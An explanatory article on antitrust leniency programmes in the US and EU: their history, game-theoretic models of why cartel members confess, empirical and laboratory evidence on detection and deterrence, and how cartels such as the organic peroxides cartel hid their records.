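The European Commission adopted its first leniency policy in 1996, but it promised applicants less than the US policy did. A company that reported a cartel nobody suspected was guaranteed only a 75 per cent reduction in its fine, though it might get up to 100 per cent. A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion faced a maximum fine of €100 million, so it might still have to pay up to €25 million after confessing. For companies that came forward after an investigation had started, the reduction was between 50 and 75 per cent.

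To qualify for these reductions, the company also had to bring "decisive evidence" of the cartel and must not have instigated or led it. Hammond objected that a company could not know beforehand whether its evidence would count as decisive. If it guessed wrong, it could be sure of only a 10 per cent reduction. The applicant in the graphite electrodes case, whose information the US investigators found so useful, would not have met this standard. Much the same criticism had led the United States to abandon its own 1978 policy.

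The European Commission revised its policy in 2002 to offer full immunity to the first company to report, as the United States did, but it kept fine reductions of up to 50 per cent for companies that cooperated later. Later applicants in Europe therefore get a reduction under the leniency policy, whereas those in the United States have to negotiate a guilty plea. The European approach gives the Commission more witnesses, but it may also make companies less afraid of not being first.

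Other countries copied the idea, first in Europe and then in Asia and Latin America. According to an OECD column on the business news site PYMNTS, OECD (2022) counted 63 active leniency programmes in 2020 in a dataset of 73 jurisdictions. A member of an international cartel may now have to apply for leniency in many countries at once, because immunity in one does not protect it in another.

### Reporting promptly

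The text of the US policy did not change again until April 2022, according to Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates*. Under the 1993 policy, a company that discovered its part in a cartel had to stop promptly but did not have to report promptly. It could leave the cartel and apply only if it began to fear that someone else would. Under the new policy, a company must report promptly once it discovers the offence to obtain immunity by either route. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Antitrust Division, warned companies against "sitting on their hands" in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* (2022).

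Applicants must now also use their "best efforts" to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve their compliance programmes (the training and checks meant to prevent such offences). Klawiter had recommended a compliance condition three years earlier.

Crowell & Moring's *More Boxes to Check for Leniency Applicants* notes that companies may still carry out a preliminary internal investigation before reporting to the Division, provided they do it in good time. But a company that decides to wait until the Division has opened its own investigation will no longer qualify. The rule gives companies a reason to confess sooner, but they cannot be sure how long the Division will let them investigate first. This brings back some of the uncertainty that discouraged applicants before 1993.

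## Why would a cartel member confess first?

A firm thinking of confessing has to guess what the other cartel members will do. Suppose firms A and B each expect to earn another 30 from their cartel. A convicted firm pays a fine of 100. If neither firm confesses, the authority has a 10 per cent chance of convicting them both. The first firm to confess receives immunity, but the cartel ends.

If both firms stay silent, each expects a profit of 30 minus a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 100, which comes to 20. This assumes, for simplicity, that convicted firms keep their profits. If only A confesses, it pays no fine and earns nothing more from the cartel, so it gets 0, while B pays 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 50.

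| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: 20, B: 20 | A: −100, B: 0 |
| A confesses | A: 0, B: −100 | A: −50, B: −50 |

Mutual silence is stable because a firm that confessed alone would get 0 instead of 20. Mutual confession is also stable, since a firm that stayed silent alone would lose 100 instead of 50. Both firms prefer mutual silence, but each has to trust the other not to confess.

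A and B need to trust each other a good deal to stay silent. If A thinks that B will confess with probability *p*, silence is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to A, and confession is worth −50*p*. Confession is therefore better for A when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2013) used a similar game in *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* to predict whether firms will confess. In their model, each company's lawyers estimate the authority's chance of winning with a slight error. When these errors are very small, each firm acts as if its partner were equally likely to confess or stay silent. In the example, confession would then cost A 25 on average and silence 40, so both firms would confess. Silence would be the safer choice only if the cartel were worth more than 60 to each firm, so the most profitable cartels are the hardest to break in this way.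 Executives who have worked together for years may also trust each other more than the model allows for.

### The threat of detection

Now suppose an investigation raises the chance of conviction to 50 per cent. Mutual silence is then worth 30 − 50 = −20 to each firm, and A does better by confessing whatever B does. If B stays silent, A gets 0 instead of losing 20, and if B confesses, A loses 50 instead of 100. Silence stops being stable once the chance of conviction passes 30 per cent. In this example of the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, both firms confess and expect to lose 50, although they would have expected to lose only 20 by staying silent.

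Detection would not have this effect without leniency. A firm that had to pay the full 100 after confessing would rather stay silent, even with a 50 per cent chance of being caught. Leniency also needs a credible threat of detection, because two firms that trust each other and expect never to be caught have no reason to confess. Marshall and colleagues quote the lawyer Wouter Wils, who wrote that "leniency can only work if the companies and individuals concerned perceive a risk" of detection by other means. Harrington and Chang (2012) pointed out in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* that the threat may weaken if leniency cases take up too many of the authority's staff.

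A firm may confess because it fears conviction or because it fears that another cartel member will confess first. Harrington (2013), in *Corporate Leniency Programs when Firms have Private Information*, called these the prosecution effect and the pre-emption effect. In his model, each member has its own information about how likely the authority is to win a conviction. Firm A may put the chance at only 10 per cent, but if it suspects that firm B has information pointing to a higher chance, it has reason to confess before B does.

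*Prosecution and Leniency Programs* describes a model in which only the authority knows how strong its case is. In this model, firms may confess even when the investigation has no chance of finding hard evidence, presumably because they can't tell a weak case from a strong one.

Defence lawyers gave Marshall and colleagues a rough estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of US leniency applications came after the Department of Justice had opened an investigation. According to Spagnolo, about half of the applications under the European Union's 2002 policy came before an EU investigation, but many of those companies may have been reacting to a US one.

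The lawyers said that earlier confessions begin when an employee reports a suspicion within the company. The board then weighs confessing against the chance of staying undetected for five years, after which the company can no longer be prosecuted. Cartel members seldom race to confess at this stage, because the others don't know about the employee's report.

In Motta and Polo's model, from *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (2003), leniency has no effect if it is available only before an investigation opens. A firm that thought the cartel worth joining will not confess soon afterwards unless it learns something new, and the only news in the model is the opening of an investigation. Motta and Polo accepted that other changes, such as the arrival of more cautious managers, might prompt an early confession in practice.

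### Why only the first firm receives immunity

If the second firm to confess also received immunity, A would lose nothing by waiting and confessing only if B did. Waiting would be worth 20 to A if B stayed silent and 0 if B confessed. When only the first firm receives immunity, waiting may cost A 100.

The rule also keeps the total punishment high when everyone tries to confess. Suppose a cartel has five members, each facing a fine of 100, and the authority has a 60 per cent chance of convicting them without help. If all stay silent, each expects to pay 60. If they all race to confess, each has a one-in-five chance of escaping the fine and expects to pay 80. If the chance of conviction without help were already 90 per cent, however, the race would reduce each member's expected fine from 90 to 80.

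In *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs*, Harrington (2008) modeled leniency when the strength of the authority's case varies over time. He found that, under plausible conditions, the authority should cancel all penalties for the first firm to confess, though partial leniency is sometimes better. He also concluded that the authority should restrict when it grants immunity, but that immunity can be worth granting even when the authority would very likely win without a witness.

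Motta and Polo, by contrast, found that the first-firm rule made leniency work less well. But in their model, the members agree in advance to confess together as soon as an investigation opens, so the rule cannot start a race to confess. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* favours an even stricter rule, under which nobody receives immunity if more than one member confesses. In the two-firm example, this would make a joint confession more expensive, but it would also remove the pre-emption effect, because if B confessed, A would pay 100 whether or not it confessed too.

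### Cheating and confessing together

Leniency can also break a cartel by making it more profitable to cheat. Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, analysed two firms that sell the same product and decide in every period whether to collude. Each earns *B* per period from the cartel. As in the earlier five-firm example, a cheat captures the whole market for one period, which here earns it 2*B*, and earns nothing once competition returns. The chance of detection in each period is ρ, the fine is *F*, and δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Firms that are caught pay the fine and start colluding again. Without leniency, the cartel can last only if

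(*B* − ρ*F*) / (1 − δ) ≥ 2*B* − ρ*F*.

The left side is the value of colluding forever, and the right side is the value of cheating once. A firm that cheats still risks a fine because it took part in the agreement before breaking it.

If the first firm to confess receives immunity, the cheat can undercut its partner and report the cartel in the same period. It then escapes the fine altogether, and the condition becomes

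(*B* − ρ*F*) / (1 − δ) ≥ 2*B*.

If the authority waives only a share *q* of the fine, the right side is 2*B* − (1 − *q*)*F*, as long as the reduced fine is smaller than the expected fine ρ*F*. Otherwise the cheat would not confess.

Suppose that each firm earns 30 in every period, the fine is again 100, and the chance of detection is again 10 per cent. Loyalty is then worth 20 per period after subtracting the expected fine of 10. Without leniency, cheating is worth 50, so the cartel lasts if δ is at least 0.6. With immunity, cheating is worth 60, so δ must be at least 0.67. Leniency therefore breaks cartels whose members value the next period's profit at between 60 and 67 per cent of today's.

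In his survey of leniency, Spagnolo calls this the "protection from fines" effect. He considers it central to deterrence because an authority can make loyalty unattractive with much smaller penalties than it would need to make the cartel unprofitable. In the example, a cartel with a δ of 0.65 would still earn each member 20 per period after expected fines, but it could not form because each member would expect the other to cheat and confess.

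Immunity adds little to the incentive to cheat when detection is unlikely. It increases the value of cheating by the fine the cheat would otherwise expect to pay, which is 10 in the example and would be 1 if the chance of detection were 1 per cent. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic concluded in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (2005) that reduced fines alone can break only cartels that were already fragile.

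Spagnolo attributes Motta and Polo's result about early leniency to their assumption that a firm that cheats on its cartel can neither be convicted nor report its partners. Such a firm has no fine to escape. The first version of Spagnolo's own model made part of the same assumption, which he later dropped as unrealistic.

### When leniency makes collusion cheaper

Any reduction in fines may also encourage cartels to form. Suppose an authority investigates 40 per cent of cartels and convicts the members in 80 per cent of those investigations. With a fine of 100, each member expects to pay 32, so a cartel that earns each of them 30 is not worth forming. Now suppose the first firm to confess during an investigation receives immunity, and the cartel's two members agree that both will confess if one opens. If each is equally likely to be first, each expects to pay half the fine in 40 per cent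 of cases, or 20 on average, and the cartel becomes profitable. If both could receive immunity, they would expect to pay nothing.

Motta and Polo showed that leniency can weaken deterrence in their model, but they still favoured it for most authorities. A confession makes conviction certain and saves the cost of proving the case, so the authority can investigate more industries. Whether this saving outweighs the loss in deterrence depends on the authority's budget. An authority that can afford to prevent cartels with investigations and full fines should not offer leniency, but one with a moderate budget should waive the whole fine for firms that confess. If the authority has so little money that firms do not fear conviction, they won't confess even if the fine is waived.

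Leniency may also help cartel members discipline one another. A firm that must pay the full fine after confessing can hardly threaten to report a partner that cheats. Leniency lowers that fine, which makes the threat more believable. Full immunity also lets the cheating firm protect itself by confessing first, but a partial reduction may be too small to persuade it to confess and still large enough to make the betrayed partner's threat believable.

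Chen and Harrington (2005), in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation*, used simulations to test partial leniency. In their model, the cartel chose its prices, and large price changes were more likely to attract suspicion. Full leniency always made collusion harder, but partial leniency sometimes made it easier than no leniency at all. They counted the US programme as partial because a successful applicant still owes damages to its customers. Leniency could also lower the prices charged by cartels it failed to prevent, because a lower price left members with less to gain from cheating.

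### Rewards for companies

An authority could offer the first firm that confesses a cash reward as well as immunity. In the game at the start of this section, a firm gets 0 if it alone confesses and expects 20 if both stay silent. With a reward of more than 20, A would do better by confessing even if it were certain that B would stay silent. Mutual silence would no longer be stable, although the chance of detection was still only 10 per cent.

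In the repeated game, the reward also has to make up for the future profits the firm gives up. If δ is 0.8, loyalty in the example is worth 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 and cheating with immunity is worth 60, so the reward has to exceed 40. If δ is 0.9, it has to exceed 140, and for very patient firms no practical reward would be enough.

In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo (2003) proposed that the first firm to report a cartel should receive all the fines the others pay. He calculated that with finite but high enough fines, this reward would deter every cartel without any inspections. The authority would not need its own money to fund the reward, and in theory it would seldom have to pay one, because firms that expected betrayal would not form a cartel. According to Spagnolo's survey, he and Buccirossi later estimated that such rewards would cut the smallest fine that deters cartels to less than a tenth of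 earlier estimates.

Spagnolo argued that firms could not exploit this scheme by taking turns to confess, because their rewards would never exceed their fines. Chen and Rey showed that taking turns can still make collusion more profitable. If A receives 100 in one period while B pays 100, and they swap places in the next, their fines and rewards cancel out. Each firm still earns 30 per period from its customers, compared with 20 if both had stayed silent and risked being caught.

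In Chen and Rey's model, therefore, a larger reward makes silent collusion harder but planned confession easier. The table shows the smallest profit per firm per period at which each kind of cartel can last, using their formulas with a δ of 0.8, a fine of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of detection.

| What the first firm to confess receives | Silent cartel | Cartel that plans to confess |
|---|---|---|
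| No leniency | 13 | 133 |
| Immunity | 17 | 67 |
| Immunity and 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Immunity and 100 | 50 | 0 |

The authority deters a cartel only if its profit is below both figures. Immunity alone does little better than no leniency. A reward of 50 deters any cartel that earns less than 33 per firm, but a reward of 100 deters none, because the members can all plan to confess. The best share of the fine to waive in this model is (1 − ρ) / (1 − δ/2). Here that is 150 per cent, which means immunity plus a reward of 50. The share falls as detection becomes more likely, because the authority has less need to reward confessions.

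Aubert and colleagues considered planned confession extremely unrealistic because executives would not want to risk prison and an authority would notice if the same firms kept returning. They also calculated that planned confession would be more profitable than silence only if the reward exceeded (1 − 2ρ)*F*, or 80 in the example. But they acknowledged that planned confession could keep a cartel going when silence no longer could. In the example, a reward of about 55 would be enough.

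The disagreement depends largely on whether a cartel can restart after it confesses. Aubert and colleagues assumed that the authority would watch the industry closely forever. When Chen and Rey added a period of close supervision to their model, the best reward increased. Large rewards are therefore reasonably safe where an authority can prevent the cartel from restarting, but hard to justify where it cannot. Laboratory subjects have also colluded and confessed together when the terms were generous enough.

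Chen and Rey found that refusing leniency to repeat offenders, to stop firms from confessing again and again, could make leniency useless. A cartel's members could confess once and then start a second cartel, in which none of them could gain immunity by betraying the others. This result assumes that the authority does not watch them closely after the first confession.

Motta and Polo dismissed rewards for guilty firms as "generally politically unfeasible". Aubert and colleagues also expected public opposition, and thought an authority might be unable to commit to very large payments.

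### Rewards for employees

Aubert and colleagues favored paying employees who report a cartel, because the cartel has to keep all its informed staff quiet, which gets more expensive the more people it needs. If four people at a company know about the cartel and the authority offers 5 to the first who reports it, the company has to make silence worth 5 to each of them, so it spends 20 to counter an offer that would cost the authority only 5.

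These payments work best alongside immunity for companies, because a firm that confesses can stop paying its staff to keep quiet, while one that cheats without confessing cannot. In the repeated example with a δ of 0.8, the authority would have to offer a company more than 40 to make it betray the cartel. If each firm had four informed employees who stayed for their whole careers, immunity for the company and a reward of just over 10 for an employee would also work. If employees stayed for only one period, just over 2 would be enough, because the firm would have to buy the silence of new people each period.

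The reward also has to cover what the employee loses by reporting. Spagnolo cites research in which whistleblowers struggled to find work and lost friends, so the reward would have to be considerably larger than these examples suggest.

Rewards may also discourage useful cooperation. Competitors sometimes exchange information about costs or demand that helps them produce more efficiently, and an employee might report this as a cartel in the hope of payment. Spagnolo reports that Aubert and colleagues found an authority could design rewards that attract only truthful reports, provided it seldom mistakes honest cooperation for collusion.

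Firms might also avoid replacing staff, since each replacement adds another person who knows about the cartel. Aubert and colleagues were less worried about this, because the cost falls on colluding firms and makes their cartel less profitable.

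## How much has leniency done to detect and deter cartels?

In theory, leniency could reduce or increase the number of cartels, so its effect has to be measured. Economists cannot count hidden cartels, but they have worked out how a successful reform should affect the cartels that authorities discover, and looked for that pattern in the records. They have also set up cartels in laboratory experiments, where they can observe all of them.

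### Discoveries before and after a reform

We can learn little from the number of cases in a single year, but the trend over several years can help. Suppose 100 cartels are operating, ten more form each year, and the authority catches 10 per cent annually. It will find ten cartels a year indefinitely. If a reform doubles the chance of detection, the authority will find 20 in the first year, but fewer in later years because fewer cartels remain. The table shows how many it would find each year.

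| Effect of the reform | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Doubles the chance of detection | 20 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Halves the number of new cartels | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Discoveries fall below their old level only if fewer cartels form. If some cartels collapse by themselves, better detection alone would even leave discoveries permanently higher, because the authority would catch some cartels that used to end unnoticed. An immediate rise in discoveries followed by a fall below the old level therefore suggests that a reform has improved both detection and deterrence.

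Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, applied a model of this kind to every criminal cartel charge the US Department of Justice brought from 1985 to 2005. The charges covered 342 cartels. Discoveries rose after the 1993 leniency reform and later fell, and Miller's statistical tests supported the view that leniency had improved both detection and deterrence.

This conclusion assumes that nothing else changed the pattern of cases, but the department also began prosecuting international cartels in the early 1990s. If large worldwide cases took staff away from small local ones, discoveries could have fallen even though just as many cartels were forming. In addition, Klawiter recalled that companies were slow to confess until ADM's fine in October 1996, so confessions may not explain a rise that began soon after August 1993. Any fall in discoveries has more than one possible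 explanation, and so does the fall in leniency applications after 2015.

Evidence from a longer period gives weaker support for leniency. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) collected 524 cartels that the department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They analysed 247 of them, leaving out bid rigging because many of those cases named a single auction rather than the period of the conspiracy. The 1993 reform had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, although there was some sign that fewer formed afterwards. Cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, which fits the theory that impatient firms are less reliable cartel members.

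Levenstein and Suslow did not know what ended each cartel, and prosecutors' changing priorities affected which cartels entered their data. Even so, their result weakens the argument that the 1993 reform broke up many existing cartels. Both data sets give some support to the claim that the reform discouraged new ones.

### How long discovered cartels had lasted

Harrington and Chang proposed judging reforms by the duration of discovered cartels, and the main test of this idea has been in Europe. An effective reform should raise the average duration at first, but the average may fall later as the reform shortens the lives of the remaining cartels.

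*Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) examined 126 cartels that the European Commission punished and sorted them by the leniency policy in force when they formed and when they ended. The table gives their average duration in months.

| When the cartel ended | Formed before July 1996 | Formed July 1996 to February 2002 | Formed after February 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
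| Before July 1996 | 82 | – | – |
| July 1996 to February 2002 | 101 | 27 | – |
| After February 2002 | 190 | 47 | 31 |

Zhou concluded that the EU's 2002 leniency reform had improved detection. Among cartels that formed before the EU had any leniency policy, those that ended after the reform had lasted more than twice as long as those that ended before 1996. Cartels that formed under a leniency policy were short-lived. Zhou found a similar pattern in US data. The European evidence on deterrence was limited, because only five cartels in the sample had formed after the reform.

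However, much of this pattern comes from the way Zhou sorted the cartels. A cartel that formed before July 1996 and ended after February 2002 must have lasted at least 67 months. One that formed after February 2002 could not have lasted much more than six years, because the sample stops in April 2008. The main statistical estimate has the same weakness. It implies that the older cartels were about 97 per cent less likely to break up in any given month under the 2002 policy than before 1996, which is too large to believe.

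A fairer comparison sorts the cartels only by when they ended. Average duration was 87 months before the 2002 reform, 121 months in the four years after it, and 97 months in the three years after that. This rise and fall fits Harrington and Chang's theory, but only 33 of the cartels ended after the reform. Leniency could also have made cartels appear to last longer, because a cooperating member can supply evidence of meetings that investigators would otherwise have missed. Zhou found similar results using the start dates that the Commission suspected but could not prove. This only partly answers the objection, since an insider's evidence may also affect which start dates the Commission suspects.

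*An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) examined the weaker 1996 policy, using 61 cartels that the Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter, but Brenner found no evidence that the policy had made cartels less stable. De (2010) also found no rise in duration. Zhou objected that both studies had mixed the early rise in duration with the later fall, so the two effects could cancel out.

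Differences between the policies may explain part of the disagreement, because only the 2002 policy guaranteed immunity to the first firm that qualified. On the day the new policy took effect, the Commission received an application from Deltafina, an Italian tobacco company. Firms applied in more than 20 cases in the first year, compared with 16 in the previous six years. Guaranteed immunity encouraged firms to come forward, though many of the cartels they reported may already have ended.

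A little evidence also comes from individual countries. Frisch's master's thesis, *The Effectiveness of the Dutch Leniency Program* (2016), applied both Miller's method and the duration method to Dutch cases from 1998 to 2015. The results suggested that detection improved and cartels became less stable after the Netherlands introduced leniency in 2002, but they only partly supported a deterrent effect.

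All these studies use cartels that authorities caught. Researchers can avoid this limitation by studying profit margins, because firms in undiscovered cartels also publish accounts. *The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2019) compared firms in countries that adopted leniency laws at different times and found that gross margins fell after adoption. This suggests that leniency lowered prices beyond the markets where authorities brought cases. But governments may also toughen competition policy in other ways when they adopt leniency, and margins can fall for many reasons at firms that don't collude.

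### When firms apply

Officials often describe leniency as a race to confess. If cartel members confess before anyone suspects them, leniency reveals cartels that the authority would have missed. But if they wait for an investigation, leniency mainly helps the authority prove what it already suspects.

In the United States, most applicants appear to wait before applying. Defence lawyers estimated the share at 80 to 90 per cent in the study published as Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, but this was an impression rather than a count.

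If the estimate is right, the growth in US applications overstates the improvement in detection. The nearly twentyfold increase that Hammond reported took applications from about one a year, all made before an investigation, to about 20. If 10 to 20 per cent of those 20 came before an investigation, unprompted confessions rose only from about one a year to between two and four.

*The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) found that 184 of 338 leniency applications in Europe, or 54 per cent, came after the Commission had begun investigating. This figure is not directly comparable with the US estimate, because the Commission also reduces the fines of firms that apply second or later. The Commission penalised only 132 cartels between 1996 and 2020, so most of the 338 applications must have come from these later firms. If the first firm's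 confession started the investigation, every later application in that case would count as coming after the investigation began.

First applicants give a better test. *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) found that more than three-quarters of them applied after their cartel had collapsed, and nearly 40 per cent waited at least a year after that. More than half applied after dawn raids. In earlier cases, according to Stephan's *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice*, the 1996 policy similarly rewarded mostly members of cartels that were failing or had already failed. Most of these cases followed US investigations or ran alongside them, and nearly half involved closely related cartels in the chemicals industry.

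Firms have good reason to confess after a cartel collapses because they no longer have cartel profits to lose. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm expected 20 from mutual silence because it still had 30 to earn. Once the cartel has ended, a silent firm earns nothing more and faces a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 100, so immunity is better even if the other firm stays silent. The long delays are harder to explain, but perhaps many firms thought that neither the authority nor their former partners would ever expose them.

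A late confession can still help the authority convict the other members and help victims recover their losses. The prospect of a former partner confessing years later may also discourage firms from joining a cartel. But a late confession does little for customers who have already paid the cartel's prices.

Investigations can also prompt firms to report cartels that the authority does not know about. Zhou found that opening an investigation into a cartel did not change the rate at which its members applied for leniency there, but it did raise the rate of applications in other markets where one of those members was also colluding. The 2002 reform increased the number of applications made before any investigation of the cartel. Leniency therefore seems to help an authority follow a cartel member from one market to another, as US investigators did in the food-additive and vitamin cases. There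 is less evidence that it regularly exposes successful cartels in industries that nobody has begun to investigate.

### Cartels in the laboratory

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues tested deterrence directly in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2011) by pairing 256 students in Rome as rival firms. In each round, both students chose a price between 0 and 12. Each earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. If one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the student with the lower price earned 296 and the other earned 20.

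Before choosing prices, the students could form a cartel by discussing them, which made them liable to a fine. After choosing, they could report the cartel secretly before seeing each other's prices, or openly afterwards. If nobody reported it, the computer detected it with a fixed probability. Each pair then had an 85 per cent chance of playing another round together, so a student who cheated could lose future profits. The students received one euro for every 200 points.

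Bigoni and colleagues compared eight sets of rules. Under the leniency rules, a student who alone reported the cartel paid no fine, and if both reported it at the same stage, each paid half. Under the ordinary rules, a student who reported the cartel still paid the full fine. The researchers also varied the fine and the chance of detection, and ran one version with no fines.

In one version, the experiment offered leniency and set a fine of 1,000 points, equal to ten rounds of competitive profit. The computer had no chance of detecting a cartel, so students could be fined only if someone reported it. They chose to form cartels nearly 50 percentage points less often than when there were no fines, and 25.8 percentage points less often than with the same fine but no leniency. In all 20 cases in which a student undercut the agreed price, that student also secretly reported the cartel.

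Adding a 2 per cent chance of detection reduced attempts to form cartels by 16 percentage points under the ordinary rules. With leniency, it reduced them by only 2.9 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The researchers also cut the fine to 200 points and raised the chance of detection to 10 per cent, which kept the expected fine at 20 points. Under leniency, attempts then rose by 9.3 percentage points. A large fine that students could avoid by betraying their partner deterred them more than a small fine that they were more likely to pay.

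This contradicts the usual economic theory of crime, in which a fine deters nobody if there is no chance of detection. It also seems to contradict the argument that leniency depends on an outside threat, but the students did face a different threat, that their partners would report them. Bigoni and colleagues therefore concluded that distrust was the main reason leniency worked in their experiment.

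Prices complicate this result. The table gives the average price when students had communicated and the average across all rounds.

| Rules | After communication | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No fines | 4.87 | 4.27 |
| Fine of 1,000, no detection, no leniency | 6.76 | 5.19 |
| Fine of 1,000, no detection, leniency | 7.93 | 4.70 |
| Fine of 1,000, 2% detection, no leniency | 5.99 | 4.15 |
| Fine of 1,000, 2% detection, leniency | 7.22 | 3.77 |
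| Fine of 200, 10% detection, no leniency | 5.72 | 4.34 |
| Fine of 200, 10% detection, leniency | 5.73 | 3.93 |

When the fine was large, the cartels that formed under leniency charged more than those under the ordinary rules, although Chen and Harrington's simulations had suggested that leniency might lower the prices of surviving cartels. Pairs who still formed a cartel may have trusted each other more, and the threat of a report may have kept them loyal. Leniency still lowered the average price across all rounds for each combination of fine and chance of detection, because there were fewer cartels.

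Without outside detection, however, the average price under leniency was 4.70, higher than the 4.27 students charged when there were no fines. A 2 per cent chance of outside detection brought the price under leniency down to 3.77. Outside detection made little difference to how often students tried to form a cartel under leniency, but it seems to have lowered the prices buyers paid considerably.

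The experiment also showed that low fines can help a cartel discipline its members, who may report the cartel to punish a partner for undercutting them. Under the ordinary rules with a fine of 200, students whose partners had undercut them reported the cartel openly in about 20 per cent of cases, although they had to pay the fine too. With a fine of 1,000 and a 2 per cent chance of detection, they did so in fewer than 3 per cent.

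A laboratory cartel is easier to break than many real ones. The students were anonymous, could exchange only proposed prices, and had no careers or friendships at stake. Only 32 students played under each set of rules, all in the same session, and they could meet one another again, so a few early betrayals might have influenced many later choices. The instructions for the version without fines did not call communication illegal, which may explain part of the difference from that version. But the instructions described cartels as illegal under both leniency and the ordinary rules, so this cannot explain the gap between those two.

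Most other experiments have also found that leniency reduces the number of cartels, but its effect depends on the setting. Dijkstra and colleagues (2021) found that it worked less well when subjects could talk freely, presumably because conversation helps people build trust. Hinloopen and Onderstal (2014) found it ineffective against bid rigging in standard auctions. Kim and Noussair (2023) found that leniency exposed more cartels but did not reduce the number that formed. Experiments therefore support the idea that distrust can deter cartels, but they cannot measure how much executives who have worked together for years distrust each other.

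### The chance of being caught

A fine's deterrent effect also depends on how likely the authority is to catch the cartel. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, estimated the chance at 13 to 17 per cent a year, using 184 US cartels convicted between 1961 and 1987. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels: The Probability of Getting Caught in the European Union*, estimated it at about 13 per cent. For developing countries, Ivaldi, Jenny and Khimich (2016), in *Cartel Damages to the Economy*, put it at no more than 24 per cent.

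Most published estimates of the share of cartels that authorities have uncovered since the Second World War are between 10 and 33 per cent. Authorities would eventually catch most cartels if an annual detection rate of 13 or 24 per cent applied to all of them. A cartel that meant to operate for six years would have a 57 per cent chance of being caught at the lower rate and an 81 per cent chance at the higher one.

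The annual figures are probably too high because they come from cartels that authorities caught. The US cartels that Levenstein and Suslow could date had lasted 6.15 years on average, which implies that about 16 per cent end each year if every cartel has the same constant chance of ending. But some cartels end without being caught. Suppose that 12 per cent fall apart by themselves each year and the authority catches only 4 per cent. The cartels it catches will still have lasted about six years on average, because any that lasted much longer would probably have fallen apart before the authority found them. The authority would catch only a quarter of all cartels, but their durations would look the same as if it caught every one. An estimate based on these durations is therefore an upper limit on the annual chance of being caught.

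Caught cartels may also differ from the rest. If some cartels are much easier to detect than others, authorities will tend to find those early, and caught cartels will look shorter-lived than cartels in general. But caught cartels will look longer-lived if some cartels are so much more fragile that many collapse before anyone finds them. According to Frisch's summary, Harrington and Wei (2015) calculated that under realistic assumptions these differences would bias estimates of average duration by only 10 to 15 per cent, in either direction.

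This result suggests that studies can still compare cartel duration before and after a reform, provided that the distortion stays about the same. It is less helpful for estimating the chance of being caught, because even an accurate average duration does not distinguish cartels that collapse on their own from those that authorities catch.

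## How have cartels adapted to leniency and detection?

Cartel members need records of one another's sales to detect cheating, but authorities can use the same records as evidence against them. Some cartels have therefore paid an outsider to keep the records.

In 1971 three producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, signed a contract to fix prices and market shares in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003), a Swiss consultancy called AC-Treuhand played a key role from the end of 1993. It organised meetings, often in Zurich, and listed the agreed market shares on pink and red papers that nobody could take out of its offices. It also refunded the participants' travel costs so that their trips would leave no trace.

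The official summary, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003), adds that AC-Treuhand monitored detailed sales data, proposed market shares and mediated disputes. Producers that deviated from their shares had to pay compensation or accept a new division of customers. A dawn raid on a producer could easily have missed the papers in Zurich, and the Commission has no general power to search offices in Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

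This arrangement cannot have been a response to EU leniency, which began in 1996. Wolters Kluwer's *EU's highest court confirms liability of cartel facilitators* notes that AC-Treuhand or its predecessor, Fides, had assisted cartels in numerous cases. The arrangement also failed to prevent a confession. The cartel broke up at the end of 1999 because its members could not agree on quotas, and early in 2000 the largest member, Akzo, gave the Commission enough evidence to obtain immunity. The cartel had lasted 29 years, longer than any other the Commission had uncovered.

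The Commission first fined AC-Treuhand, an outside organiser of cartels, only €1,000 because punishing an organiser was largely new. It later fined the firm €174,000 for each of two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. AC-Treuhand objected that it sold nothing in those markets and so had not agreed to restrict its own business. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law covers anyone who knowingly helps a cartel pursue its aims. An outside organiser can therefore be fined too, and cartel members have to trust it as well as one another. However, fines this small give the organiser little reason to confess.

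Cartels have other ways to hide. They can tell fewer employees about the collusion, as ADM did with its lysine sales staff, or vary their bids to get past screens. Some limit how much they collude, as Swiss construction firms did when they rigged some projects and competed for others. People may also hide evidence during a raid. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the UK's competition authority recently imposed its first civil penalties on individuals for doing this. Nobody can say how common these methods are, because the known examples come from cartels that authorities caught.

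### Threats against a member that confesses

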